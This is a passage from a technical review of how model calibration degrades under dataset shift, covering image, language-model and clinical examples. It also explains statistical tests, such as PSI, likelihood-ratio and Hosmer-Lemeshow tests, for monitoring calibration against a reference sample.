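Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this work in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They count this as covariate shift because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They ran a similar test on 37 million records of online advertisements, where the model forecasts whether a user will click. In that test, they replaced a share of the inputs with random values and increased the share in steps.

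The experiments compared a plain network with several alternatives. One was temperature scaling, fitted on clean data. Dropout switched off random parts of the network and averaged the forecasts over many runs. An ensemble averaged the forecasts of ten networks that started from different random weights. Variational methods learned a distribution over the network's weights instead of single values.

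Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the distortion grew. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted versions of each dataset and, for images, the upper quartile as well.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
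| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

The best-known finding is that recalibration on clean data does not reliably carry over to shifted data. On images, temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew. This is because a temperature fitted on clean images corrects only the overconfidence present on those images, and distorted images produce more of it. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made both the ECE and the Brier score worse.

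Ensembles stayed best calibrated on shifted images, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under strong distortion than the original, so extra capacity does not explain the ensembles' advantage. The ranking of methods varied between datasets. A variational method did best on rotated handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems and did very badly on the advertising data.

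Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, replaced artificial distortions with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles still helped, and models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most reliable way to improve calibration after a shift was to add a few pictures of unrelated textures to the data used to fit the correction, though this often made calibration slightly worse on unshifted data.

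### Language models moved to new tasks

Training can improve the numerical confidence that a language model states. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with numerical answers. The models gave one probability of success before reasoning and another after answering. The training rewarded the second for being close to 1 when the answer was right and close to 0 when it was wrong. *CALIBER* then tested the second probability, without further training, on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions) and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

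| | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: accuracy | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 7B: ECE | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 7B: AUROC | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 30B: accuracy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 30B: ECE | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B: AUROC | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Much of the benefit carried over. Before this training, the smaller model's ECE was 0.42 on GPQA, 0.28 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on SimpleQA. After it, the calibration errors are still mostly several times larger than on maths. On SimpleQA the smaller model was right 5% of the time. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence of about 35%. The maths figures are also slightly optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each model to report.

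Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fitted corrections without knowing which answers were right. They sampled two answers to each question and used agreement between them as a stand-in for correctness. In the simplest version, they took the average probability the model assigned to the words of its response and recalibrated it by isotonic regression. Over nine reasoning models and two maths datasets, this reduced the ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 when they fitted and tested the correction on the same dataset. When they fitted it on one dataset and tested it on the other, the ECE was 0.140, worse than with no correction.

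Other changes of dataset made the correction less inaccurate. A correction fitted on some languages, such as the Romance ones, reduced the ECE on maths questions in other languages from 0.135 to 0.081. A correction fitted on one set of general questions and tested on another reduced the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180, although one fitted on the test set's own kind of questions reached 0.094. A version that learned a new score from the model's internal activations was more robust and reached 0.095 when fitted on one maths dataset and tested on another. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between word probabilities and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

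### Corrections moved between domains

A language model can also act as a judge that estimates the probability that another model's answer is right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to such judges' probabilities in one domain and applied them in another. The eight domains included arithmetic, programming and summarisation. The study covered 1,176 transfers, using 13 judges and two models that supplied the answers. In the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges, the probabilities were very poorly calibrated before correction, with an average ECE of 0.39.

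Temperature scaling fitted on another domain usually helped, but it made the Brier score worse in 13% of transfers. Platt scaling made it worse in 34%, probably because it also fits a constant that reflects the share of right answers in the source domain, and that share differs in other domains. A temperature fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new domain made the score worse in only 9% of cases.

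Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new domain did harm in only 12% of cases, even though each source domain had supplied more answers for fitting (24). This suggests that where the labels came from mattered more than how many there were. Platt scaling from another domain made the forecasts worse on average for four stronger judges and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model in the study. When a judge's raw probabilities are already fairly good, a correction has less room to improve them and more room to make them worse, though Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive rather than established.

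To test the theory directly, they also built artificial shifts of known kinds from the judges' own records. Under a strong covariate shift, weighting the source cases reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the exact weights would have. Under label shift, correcting for the known change in the base rate reduced the score from 0.233 to 0.173. No correction helped under concept shift, as expected.

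Neither correction worked on real changes of domain. Weighting made no difference because a simple classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly, which left too little overlap for weighting to work. The label-shift correction made the results worse in 49% of transfers. Both methods are sound when their assumptions hold, but moving from arithmetic to summarisation violated the assumptions of both.

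The difference between the two domains' shares of right answers did not reliably predict a failed transfer. In the main set, its correlation with the change in Platt scaling's Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a second model supplied the answers. The link can fail because individual forecasts can become wrong while the overall share of right answers stays the same, as with concept shift at an unchanged base rate.

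### Wrong probabilities and scores without information

In the experiments so far, confidence usually kept some ability to rank answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it had almost none. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on three sets of 500 biomedical questions. Its accuracy was 72% and its AUROC 0.78 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 81% and 0.89 on a broader set of health and biology questions. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each, accuracy fell to 15% and AUROC to 0.506, about what ranking the answers at random would give.

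She and her colleagues call this a loss of calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, and whether the problem can be repaired depends on which of the two it is. They tried several corrections, and none raised the AUROC above 0.507. Some could not have changed it, because they keep the order of the scores. Giving more weight to confidence on questions that resembled the licensing exam could have changed the order, but the resulting AUROC was 0.503.

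These two failures call for different responses:

- The probabilities are wrong, but the ranking survives. When Finlay and colleagues' larger model moved from maths to TriviaQA, its ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.111 while its AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Recalibration on labelled TriviaQA questions could correct the probabilities and keep the ranking.
- The ranking is gone. The best possible recalibration on MedXpertQA would give every question a forecast of about 15%. That forecast would be calibrated, and it would warn a hospital that most answers are wrong, but it could not pick out the answers to trust.

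The researchers wanted to use the model's confidence to decide when it should look up medical texts before answering. Looking them up every time raised accuracy on MedXpertQA from 15% to 26%. No confidence threshold did better, even when the researchers chose it with hindsight.

The AUROC estimate is imprecise because only about 74 of the 500 answers were right. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.58, which rules out a useful ranking but not a weak one. The same confidence signal scores 0.45 and 0.39 elsewhere in the paper, but the 0.39 comes from a sample of 200 questions, and these results are not enough to conclude that high confidence indicates a wrong answer.

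Five larger models, which stated their confidence in words, had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61 on 200 of the specialist questions. For three, this was a clear drop from more than 0.8 on the licensing exam. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already near 0.5 on the exam, so harder questions cannot explain their low AUROCs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only about eight of its 200 exam questions wrong, too few to measure its AUROC on the exam well.

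A model can have a low ECE even when its forecasts don't rank right answers above wrong ones. In one of Finlay and colleagues' comparison runs, the larger model output its confidence only before reasoning. On maths its ECE was 0.023, practically as good as that of their own method, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. It seems to have given nearly every problem a forecast close to its average accuracy of 83%. A constant forecast of 0.83 would have an ECE of 0.21 on GPQA, 0.21 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on SimpleQA, close to the observed values of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76.

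Accuracy can also mislead. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a small classifier that estimates whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the classifier's ECE was 0.81, and only 14% of its decisions were right at the threshold carried over from development. A threshold chosen on the benchmark raised this to 87%, but reversing every original decision would have given 86%. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the scores still ranked the cases correctly, and the AUROC is needed to check that.

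*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) argues that in many deployment shifts the questions mainly become slightly easier or harder while the ranking stays informative, so adding one constant to every logit is often enough to restore calibration. This adjustment has the same form as the correction for label shift. The argument is plausible for the move to TriviaQA, but on MedXpertQA the ranking was uninformative.

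### Does calibration fall faster than accuracy?

ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If accuracy falls by ten points and average confidence stays the same, a model that was already overconfident at every confidence level gains about ten points of ECE. Whether calibration worsens faster or slower than accuracy depends mostly on how far confidence falls.

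It hardly fell in an experiment that Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, and tested the model on other sets.

| Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99.3% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97.5% |

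If the model was overconfident throughout, the last column is its average confidence, which stayed near 98% while accuracy fell by more than 20 points. ECE therefore rose by almost as much as accuracy fell. Most of that rise came from the questions being harder, not from the move to a new dataset. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its accuracy there was 81.3% and its ECE 17.2%, nearly as bad as after the transfer.

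Training aimed at calibration can make a model's confidence fall further when its accuracy falls. On GPQA, the accuracy of Finlay and colleagues' smaller model fell by 40 points, but its ECE rose by only 6.5 points. The larger model's accuracy fell by 24 points and its ECE rose by 0.3 points.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, found that calibration can improve while accuracy and AUROC get worse. They trained BERT, an older language model, to mark the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then applied it to financial news and to tweets on general topics. The share of marked names that were right fell from 67% on filings to 39% on news and 35% on tweets. The ECE fell from 0.102 to 0.071 and 0.074, so average confidence must have fallen too. But the AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.63 and 0.62, which means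 confidence lost most of its ability to separate right names from wrong ones. Someone who monitored only the ECE would have seen a slight improvement.

In the advertising experiment, by contrast, most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from calibration. Ovadia and colleagues showed this by splitting the score into calibration error and the remainder. Together, the studies do not support a general rule that calibration fails first. Their results differ partly because they use different models and partly because they measure different things. Even a comparison of ECE between models depends on their accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) controls for accuracy in several ways and finds that the ranking by raw ECE often changes. On the most stable dataset, the ranking stayed the same under every control in only half of the comparisons.

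### Limits of the design

The size of the effect depends largely on which shift the experimenter chooses. The ECE of Finlay and colleagues' smaller model averages 0.157 over the three new question sets, but only 0.088 without SimpleQA. Neither average estimates a deployed model's ECE, because the question sets are not a random sample of future uses.

The choice of shift also affects which methods look best. The evidence for several methods designed to keep models calibrated under shift came mainly from artificially distorted images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that these methods were not reliably better than simpler corrections on natural shifts.

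Moving to another dataset usually changes several things at once. Zheng and colleagues point out that their filings, news and tweets differ in topic, period, how often names appear and how people labelled them, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the loss. Distorting an image isolates the cause much better, but it produces inputs that hardly occur in the clean data. As with the judges' change of domain, this leaves little overlap for the corrections based on weights. Those corrections are better suited to a hospital whose patient population gets slightly older each year, because most of its current patients resemble some in the reference dataset.

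Most of the shifts are also abrupt and large, so a monitor would detect them easily. The gap between the Llama model's confidence and its accuracy grew by about 12 percentage points from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge. The standard error of the accuracy is about 4 points with outcomes for 100 questions, so the change would be obvious. EuroSCORE's overestimate of the death rate, by contrast, grew by only about 0.33 points a year. A monitor would need about 26,000 operations to detect one year's growth equally clearly, which is close to the number in the EuroSCORE records for a whole year in Great Britain and Ireland.

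## Statistical tests of current outcomes against a reference sample

A current window is a sample, so its event frequencies will differ from those of the reference dataset by chance even if nothing has changed. A statistical test sets a limit on this difference that chance alone would rarely exceed. The limits in this section apply to a single comparison between one window with known outcomes and the reference dataset. Repeating the comparison every month, as in continuous monitoring, raises the chance of at least one false alarm above the stated rate.

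### The base rate

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a forecast of 0.10, and 130 of them have the event. If the forecasts were right, the number of events would average 100 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5. The z statistic is the difference divided by this standard deviation:

z = (130 − 100) / 9.5 = 3.2.

Chance alone takes z beyond ±1.96 in 5% of samples and beyond ±3.2 in about 0.2%.

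Now compare the same window with a reference sample of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the event. The reference sample has its own error, because another sample from the same period might easily have had 90 events or 110. Over both samples the event rate is 11.5%, and

z = (0.13 − 0.10) / √(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 2.1.

If the event rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large (z = 2.1) in about 3.5% of comparisons. With 1,000 events among 10,000 reference patients, this z would be 3.0. The z of 3.2 is evidence that the forecasts are now too low, while the z of 2.1 is weaker evidence that the event has become more common since the reference period.

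The reference sample also has sampling error, which is easy to forget. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a credit scoring example in which men make up 50% of the 100,000 customers used to develop a model and 50.5% of 100,000 later customers. They calculate that chance would produce a difference this large only 0.15% of the time, but they treat the original 50% as exact. Allowing for error in both samples raises the figure to 2.5%. *popmon* (Brugman, Sostak and colleagues, 2022) describes monitoring software from ING Bank whose tests allow for error in both samples.

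When forecasts vary between patients, the base rate can rise simply because the patients are sicker, and the forecasts may have risen with it. It is then better to compare the average error, outcome minus forecast, in the two samples:

z = (average error now − average error then) / √(variance now / cases now + variance then / cases then),

where each variance is that of the individual errors. Like the observed-to-expected ratio, this misses errors that cancel.

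### The distribution of forecasts and inputs

A comparison of forecasts or inputs needs no outcomes, which is why banks rely on it while they wait a year to see which customers default. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of reference forecasts ≤ s − share of current forecasts ≤ s|.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. If age and blood pressure each keep the same distribution but become more strongly correlated, the D value for each should stay small.

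Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of inputs. One defines a similarity between two cases that falls with the distance between them, then computes

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the statistic is zero on average. To find the limit, one shuffles the cases between the samples many times and recomputes the statistic each time.

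The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure in banking. It sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share of the current cases, p, with its share of the reference cases, q:

PSI = sum over bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

By convention, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example that Lewis published in 1994 without stating a statistical hypothesis. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead sets the upper cut-off at 0.2.

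The cut-offs ignore sample size. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bins and no change in the population, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases but in none of the samples of 200. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, and only 0.03% of samples of 500 cases reached 0.25. They present this as a failure to detect change, although a cut-off of 0.25 should not trigger when the true value is 0.1. Nobody has shown why a shift starts to matter at 0.25, which is the cut-off's real weakness.

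The ambiguity example from the theory section shows that a low PSI can be misleading. The share of patients with a forecast of 0.50 rose from 20% to 30%, and all other patients had a forecast of 0.10. The PSI is 0.05, which is too low to trigger action. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a standard z-test comparing the two shares gives z = 5.2. Under label shift, this change means the base rate rose from 18% to 41%.

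A single small bin can also make the PSI high. A bin that grows from 1% to 8% of cases adds 0.15, and a bin that is empty in only one of the samples makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the PSI so that users can test it properly. Potgieter and colleagues replace the PSI with a chi-squared statistic and let the user state a tolerable shift, such as 5 percentage points in any bin. Their cut-offs depend on the sample size and the number of bins, but they too treat the reference shares as exact.

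In *Failing Loudly*, an early systematic study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on images. They altered test sets of handwritten digits and everyday objects by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. The best method applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of a classifier's ten class probabilities, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the ten tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 pictures, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. MMD on the raw pixels detected 55% of the shifts with 1,000 pictures. Removing examples of one class, a form of label shift, was hard to detect, and the best method found it only 40% of the time with 1,000 pictures. These rates average over only five random splits of the data and depend on the chosen mix of shifts, so they do not predict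 the detection rate for a deployed model.

Later work has applied similar comparisons to AI agents and has also had to account for sampling error. *Recursive Governance* (2026) converts records of an agent's reasoning to numerical vectors and compares the average of 100 recent records with the average of 500 reference records. The alarm limit is correct when it is based on samples of these same sizes. A limit based on how far apart the averages of two halves of the reference records usually are, with 250 records in each half, is too low because an average of 100 records is noisier than an average of 250. With that limit, an unchanged agent set off the alarm about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

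### Why these tests cannot replace outcomes

Inputs can shift without a loss of calibration, because forecasts that equal the true risks stay calibrated under covariate shift. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy can also be unaffected. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their statistical tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

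One proposed way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to label the new cases that look least like the reference data and check the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but it overstates the harm if the unusual cases are rare. It also doesn't measure calibration across the whole window, which would require labelling a random sample.

Calibration can also worsen without a shift in the inputs. In the invented hospital's later year, only the outcomes changed, so the PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are both zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of higher inflation or interest rates, which can make borrowers less able to repay while their recorded characteristics stay the same. They also point out that shifts in two inputs can offset each other and leave the average forecast almost unchanged, so a stable average doesn't show that the inputs are stable.

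### The calibration intercept and slope

The logistic map used for recalibration also gives a more detailed test of calibration. Write g for a forecast after the map with constant a and slope b. The log-likelihood measures how well the map fits the outcomes y:

log L(a, b) = sum over cases of [y ln g + (1 − y) ln(1 − g)].

The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the best-fitting values, â and b̂, with a = 0 and b = 1, which leave the forecasts unchanged:

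LR = 2 × [log L(â, b̂) − log L(0, 1)].

When forecasts are calibrated and the sample is reasonably large, LR exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases. The hospital's later year gives LR = 59.6, which is very strong evidence of miscalibration. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, apply the test to a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. On 10,000 test pictures, the slope was 0.17 and the test strongly rejected calibration. According to their fitted values, a forecast of 0.99 should have been about 0.66.

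To test for a change since the reference period, we combine both samples and add a variable W that is 1 for current cases and 0 for reference cases:

logit(chance of the event) = a + b × logit(forecast) + c × W + d × W × logit(forecast).

If c = d = 0, the same map fits both samples. The test compares the fit with and without these two terms, again with a 5% limit of 5.99. Miscalibration that is the same in both samples does not trigger the test, because a and b absorb it. For the hospital, LR is 31.5, about half the earlier value, because the reference year now adds its own sampling error. With a tenth as many patients in both years and the same proportions, LR would be 5.96 against the forecasts and 3.1 against the reference, both below the limit even though the forecasts would be just as miscalibrated.

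The test is well suited to errors that follow a straight line on the logit scale, and *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) uses it as the benchmark for other tests in that setting. But it can miss a curved error completely. Suppose a model gives three groups of 1,000 patients forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the event occurs in 25%, 40% and 85% of them, respectively. The best-fitting map is a = 0 and b = 1, so LR is zero. Yet the middle group had 400 events when the model predicted 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations.

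### The whole curve

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test sorts cases into groups by forecast, usually ten, and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected events:

HL = sum over groups of (observed − expected)² / [n × f × (1 − f)],

where n is the number of cases in the group and f is their average forecast. For forecasts fixed in advance, one compares HL with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. If the model was fitted to the same data, the usual number is two fewer. The statistic does not show whether forecasts are too high or too low, and it depends on the choice of groups.

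Spiegelhalter's z-test is also common and does not require grouping the forecasts. It multiplies each error by (1 − 2 × forecast), which gives errors at forecasts near 0.5 almost no weight. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by its standard deviation.

| Test against the forecasts | 5% limit | Hospital's later year | Three-forecast example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total events, z | ±1.96 | −7.2 | 0 |
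| Spiegelhalter's z | ±1.96 | −4.7 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio for a = 0, b = 1 | 5.99 | 59.6 | 0 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, one group per forecast | 5.99 for two groups, 7.81 for three | 54.2 | 71.3 |

In the three-forecast example, only the Hosmer-Lemeshow (HL) test detects the error, but it loses this advantage when the groups are too small. Suppose small random differences between the forecasts split the 1,000 forecasts of 0.10, which had 130 events, into ten groups of 100 with 13 events each. Each group is one standard deviation above its expected 10 events, so HL is 10 with ten degrees of freedom. This is not significant, although the total gave z = 3.2. Real counts are less even, which makes the grouped test slightly more likely to detect the error. If the true rate rises from 10% to 13%, the grouped test detects it about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the test on the total.

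Bins with few cases can also show large changes by chance. ValidMind's *CalibrationCurveDrift*, a test in a model-monitoring library, computes the percentage change in event frequency between the reference and current data for each bin. With 100 cases per bin in each sample and a true frequency of 10%, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, or 42% of the true frequency. A limit of 20% would flag more than half of such bins even if the true frequency had not changed.

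Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, test calibration without bins. They sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast, divided by the standard deviation expected for the final total. If the forecasts are calibrated, this total behaves like a random walk. Its final value is the z statistic for total events. They then subtract the straight line joining the start and end of the walk and take the largest remaining deviation, which detects errors that cancel over the whole range. The final value and the largest deviation are independent in large samples, so Sadatsafavi and Petkau combine them into one test.

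Sadatsafavi and Petkau tried the combined test on two models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack, developed on data from outside the United States and tested on 23,034 American patients. One model was developed on 17,796 patients and the other on only 500. Their c-statistics were almost equal, at 0.814 and 0.810. The combined test found no clear miscalibration in the larger model (p = 0.27) but strong evidence of it in the smaller one (p < 0.001). A test on total deaths would not have detected the smaller model's miscalibration (p = 0.49) because its errors offset each other. The model overestimated risk by 8.6 percentage points on average for patients with forecasts above 0.23 and slightly underestimated it for the many patients below. Their simulations suggest that the combined test's false-alarm rate is accurate when the sample has at least about 40 to 72 events, depending on the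 base rate.

Many other comparisons of tests concern a model's fit to its own development data, so they need careful interpretation. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, simulated more than 20 tests and found that several were more powerful than Hosmer-Lemeshow. They also report that the likelihood-ratio test of a = 0 and b = 1 had essentially no power. Their design guarantees this result, because an ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 on the data used to fit it. On later data, with the model fixed, the test can be very powerful, as the hospital example shows.

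Ebrahim and El-Kotory also recommend looking at a smoothed calibration curve. In their example of 188 births, a model that left out known interactions between inputs passed nearly every test, but its curve wavered around the diagonal. By itself, the wavering is weak evidence against the model, because a curve from so few births will waver by chance. For example, the observed rate in a group of 40 births with a risk of 0.45 has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

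A bootstrap confidence band shows how much the difference between two calibration curves is likely to vary by chance. To compare two periods, an analyst fits a smooth calibration curve to each sample and subtracts the reference curve from the current one. The analyst then resamples the reference cases and the current cases separately, with replacement and at their original sizes, and repeats the calculation perhaps 2,000 times. At each forecast probability, the middle 95% of the differences form the band. Where the band excludes zero, calibration has probably changed.

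For the hospital, the usual formula gives about the same result as the bootstrap. The event frequency fell by 20 percentage points at a forecast of 0.50 (95% interval 11 to 29) and by 5 points at a forecast of 0.10 (95% interval 2 to 8). These differences compare event frequencies at the same forecast, so a change in the mix of forecasts does not distort them.

Such a band is valid at each forecast separately. Over a whole curve, it has more than a 5% chance of excluding zero somewhere. To correct for this, one divides the deviations in each bootstrap sample by their standard errors, records the largest along the curve, and widens the band until it covers 95% of these maxima. The band is reliable only where both samples have enough cases.

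### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. For a base rate that rises from r to r′, with equal numbers of cases in the reference and the window, a power of 80% at the 5% limit requires about

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r) + r′(1 − r′))]² / (r′ − r)²

cases in each, where m is the average of r and r′.

| Change to detect | Reference | Current cases needed |
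|---|---|---|
| 10% to 13% | Treated as exact | 840 |
| 10% to 13% | 10,000 cases | 930 |
| 10% to 13% | As many as current | 1,770 |
| 10% to 11.5% | As many as current | 6,700 |

With 1,000 cases in each sample, as in the first example, the power to detect a 3-point rise in the rate is only 56%, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that no such rise has occurred.

Detecting a change in the slope takes more cases than detecting a change in the base rate. With the hospital's mix of forecasts, 1,000 patients give a slope with a standard error of about 0.08 in the reference year. Detecting a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 with 80% power would take about 2,800 patients in each sample. The number also depends on how widely the forecasts vary, because nearly identical forecasts provide hardly any information about the slope.

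With very large samples, by contrast, a test can detect differences too small to matter. With 100,000 cases in each sample, a rise from 10.0% to 10.3% gives z = 2.2 but would change few decisions. *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (2019) observes that a test will reject any model if the sample is large enough, since no model is exactly right, and that the rejection does not show where the error lies.

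One remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. If a hospital accepts rises of up to 2 percentage points, it subtracts 2 points from the observed difference before dividing by the standard error, and raises an alarm only if the result exceeds 1.64. The rise from 10.0% to 10.3% no longer triggers an alarm, but the test also misses the rise from 10% to 13% among 1,000 patients, where the result is only 0.7. The hospital would need about 12,600 patients in each sample to detect that rise reliably. A tolerance therefore suits large samples, and the hospital should base it on the size of error that would change treatment.

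### Subgroups

A test on all patients can miss a serious failure in a small subgroup. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients with a forecast of 0.10 belong to one subgroup, and their true risk doubles to 0.20. The expected number of events among all 1,000 patients rises from 100 to 110, which gives z = 1.1. Within the subgroup, it rises from 10 to 20, which gives z = 3.3. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot separate calibration curves for women before and after menopause in their ovarian tumour example.

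With 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each subgroup at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) brings that chance back to about 5%, but z must then exceed 3.0. The subgroup above still exceeds this limit when its outcomes are tested against the forecasts. Against a reference subgroup of 100 patients with 10 events, z is only 2.0, so the hospital could not show that the risk had changed.

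Forecasts may also be too low for a subgroup that nobody thought to define. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test that searches for such subgroups. They train several models on part of the data to predict where the original forecasts are too low. They then rank the remaining cases by predicted error and, starting from the top, add up the actual errors, weighted by the predicted ones. If the forecasts are too low for some group, the running total rises steeply at first and then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest value the total reaches. They set the limit for this statistic by simulating outcomes in which the true risks exceed the forecasts by exactly the tolerated amount. Because they search and test on different cases, the search does not inflate the false-alarm rate.

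The test was applied to a model of one-year mortality at a San Francisco hospital, using samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. It detected underestimated risks in up to 100% of repetitions, more than five times as often as the other tests. Further analysis traced the problem to patients under 60 with forecasts above 40%. Checking by age alone would have grouped these patients with the many low-risk patients under 60.

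Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used the same test on leading skin-cancer models. They found that the models often overestimated risk on new data, which comparing AUROCs between subgroups would not reveal. One of their two datasets had only 603 images, 95 of them melanomas, and too few patients with darker skin to evaluate the models for that group.

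## Continuous monitoring and the simulations that test it

A hospital that tests a stable model every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%. Staff who investigate a few of these alarms and find nothing will start to ignore the monitor.

The daily comparisons are not independent if the hospital compares every window with the same reference sample. The average is still about 18 false alarms a year, but the number for a particular hospital depends on how accurate its reference is. Suppose the reference holds as many cases as each day's window. If the reference's event rate is exactly right, the hospital will have about 2 false alarms a year. If the rate is off by two standard errors, there will be about 80, nearly all in the same direction, and they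 will look like a real change.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, z must exceed 3.8 instead of 1.96. In the earlier example, the event rate rises from 10% to 13% among patients with a forecast of 0.10. With 1,000 patients a day, the correction lowers the chance of detecting the rise on a given day from 86% to 28%, so an alarm still comes within four days on average. With 100 patients a day, the chance is only about 1%, and detection takes months. It takes this long because each test uses only one day of data, even though ten days would provide 1,000 patients.

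Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far does combine them, but the usual limits are then wrong too. A 5% test repeated at ten equally spaced points has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and at 100 points the chance is 37%. If the checks never end, a false alarm is certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrate this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated yes-or-no outcomes with a fixed probability of 0.6. The error rate of an ordinary confidence bound stayed within its 10% limit when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded that limit when they recalculated the bound as data arrived.

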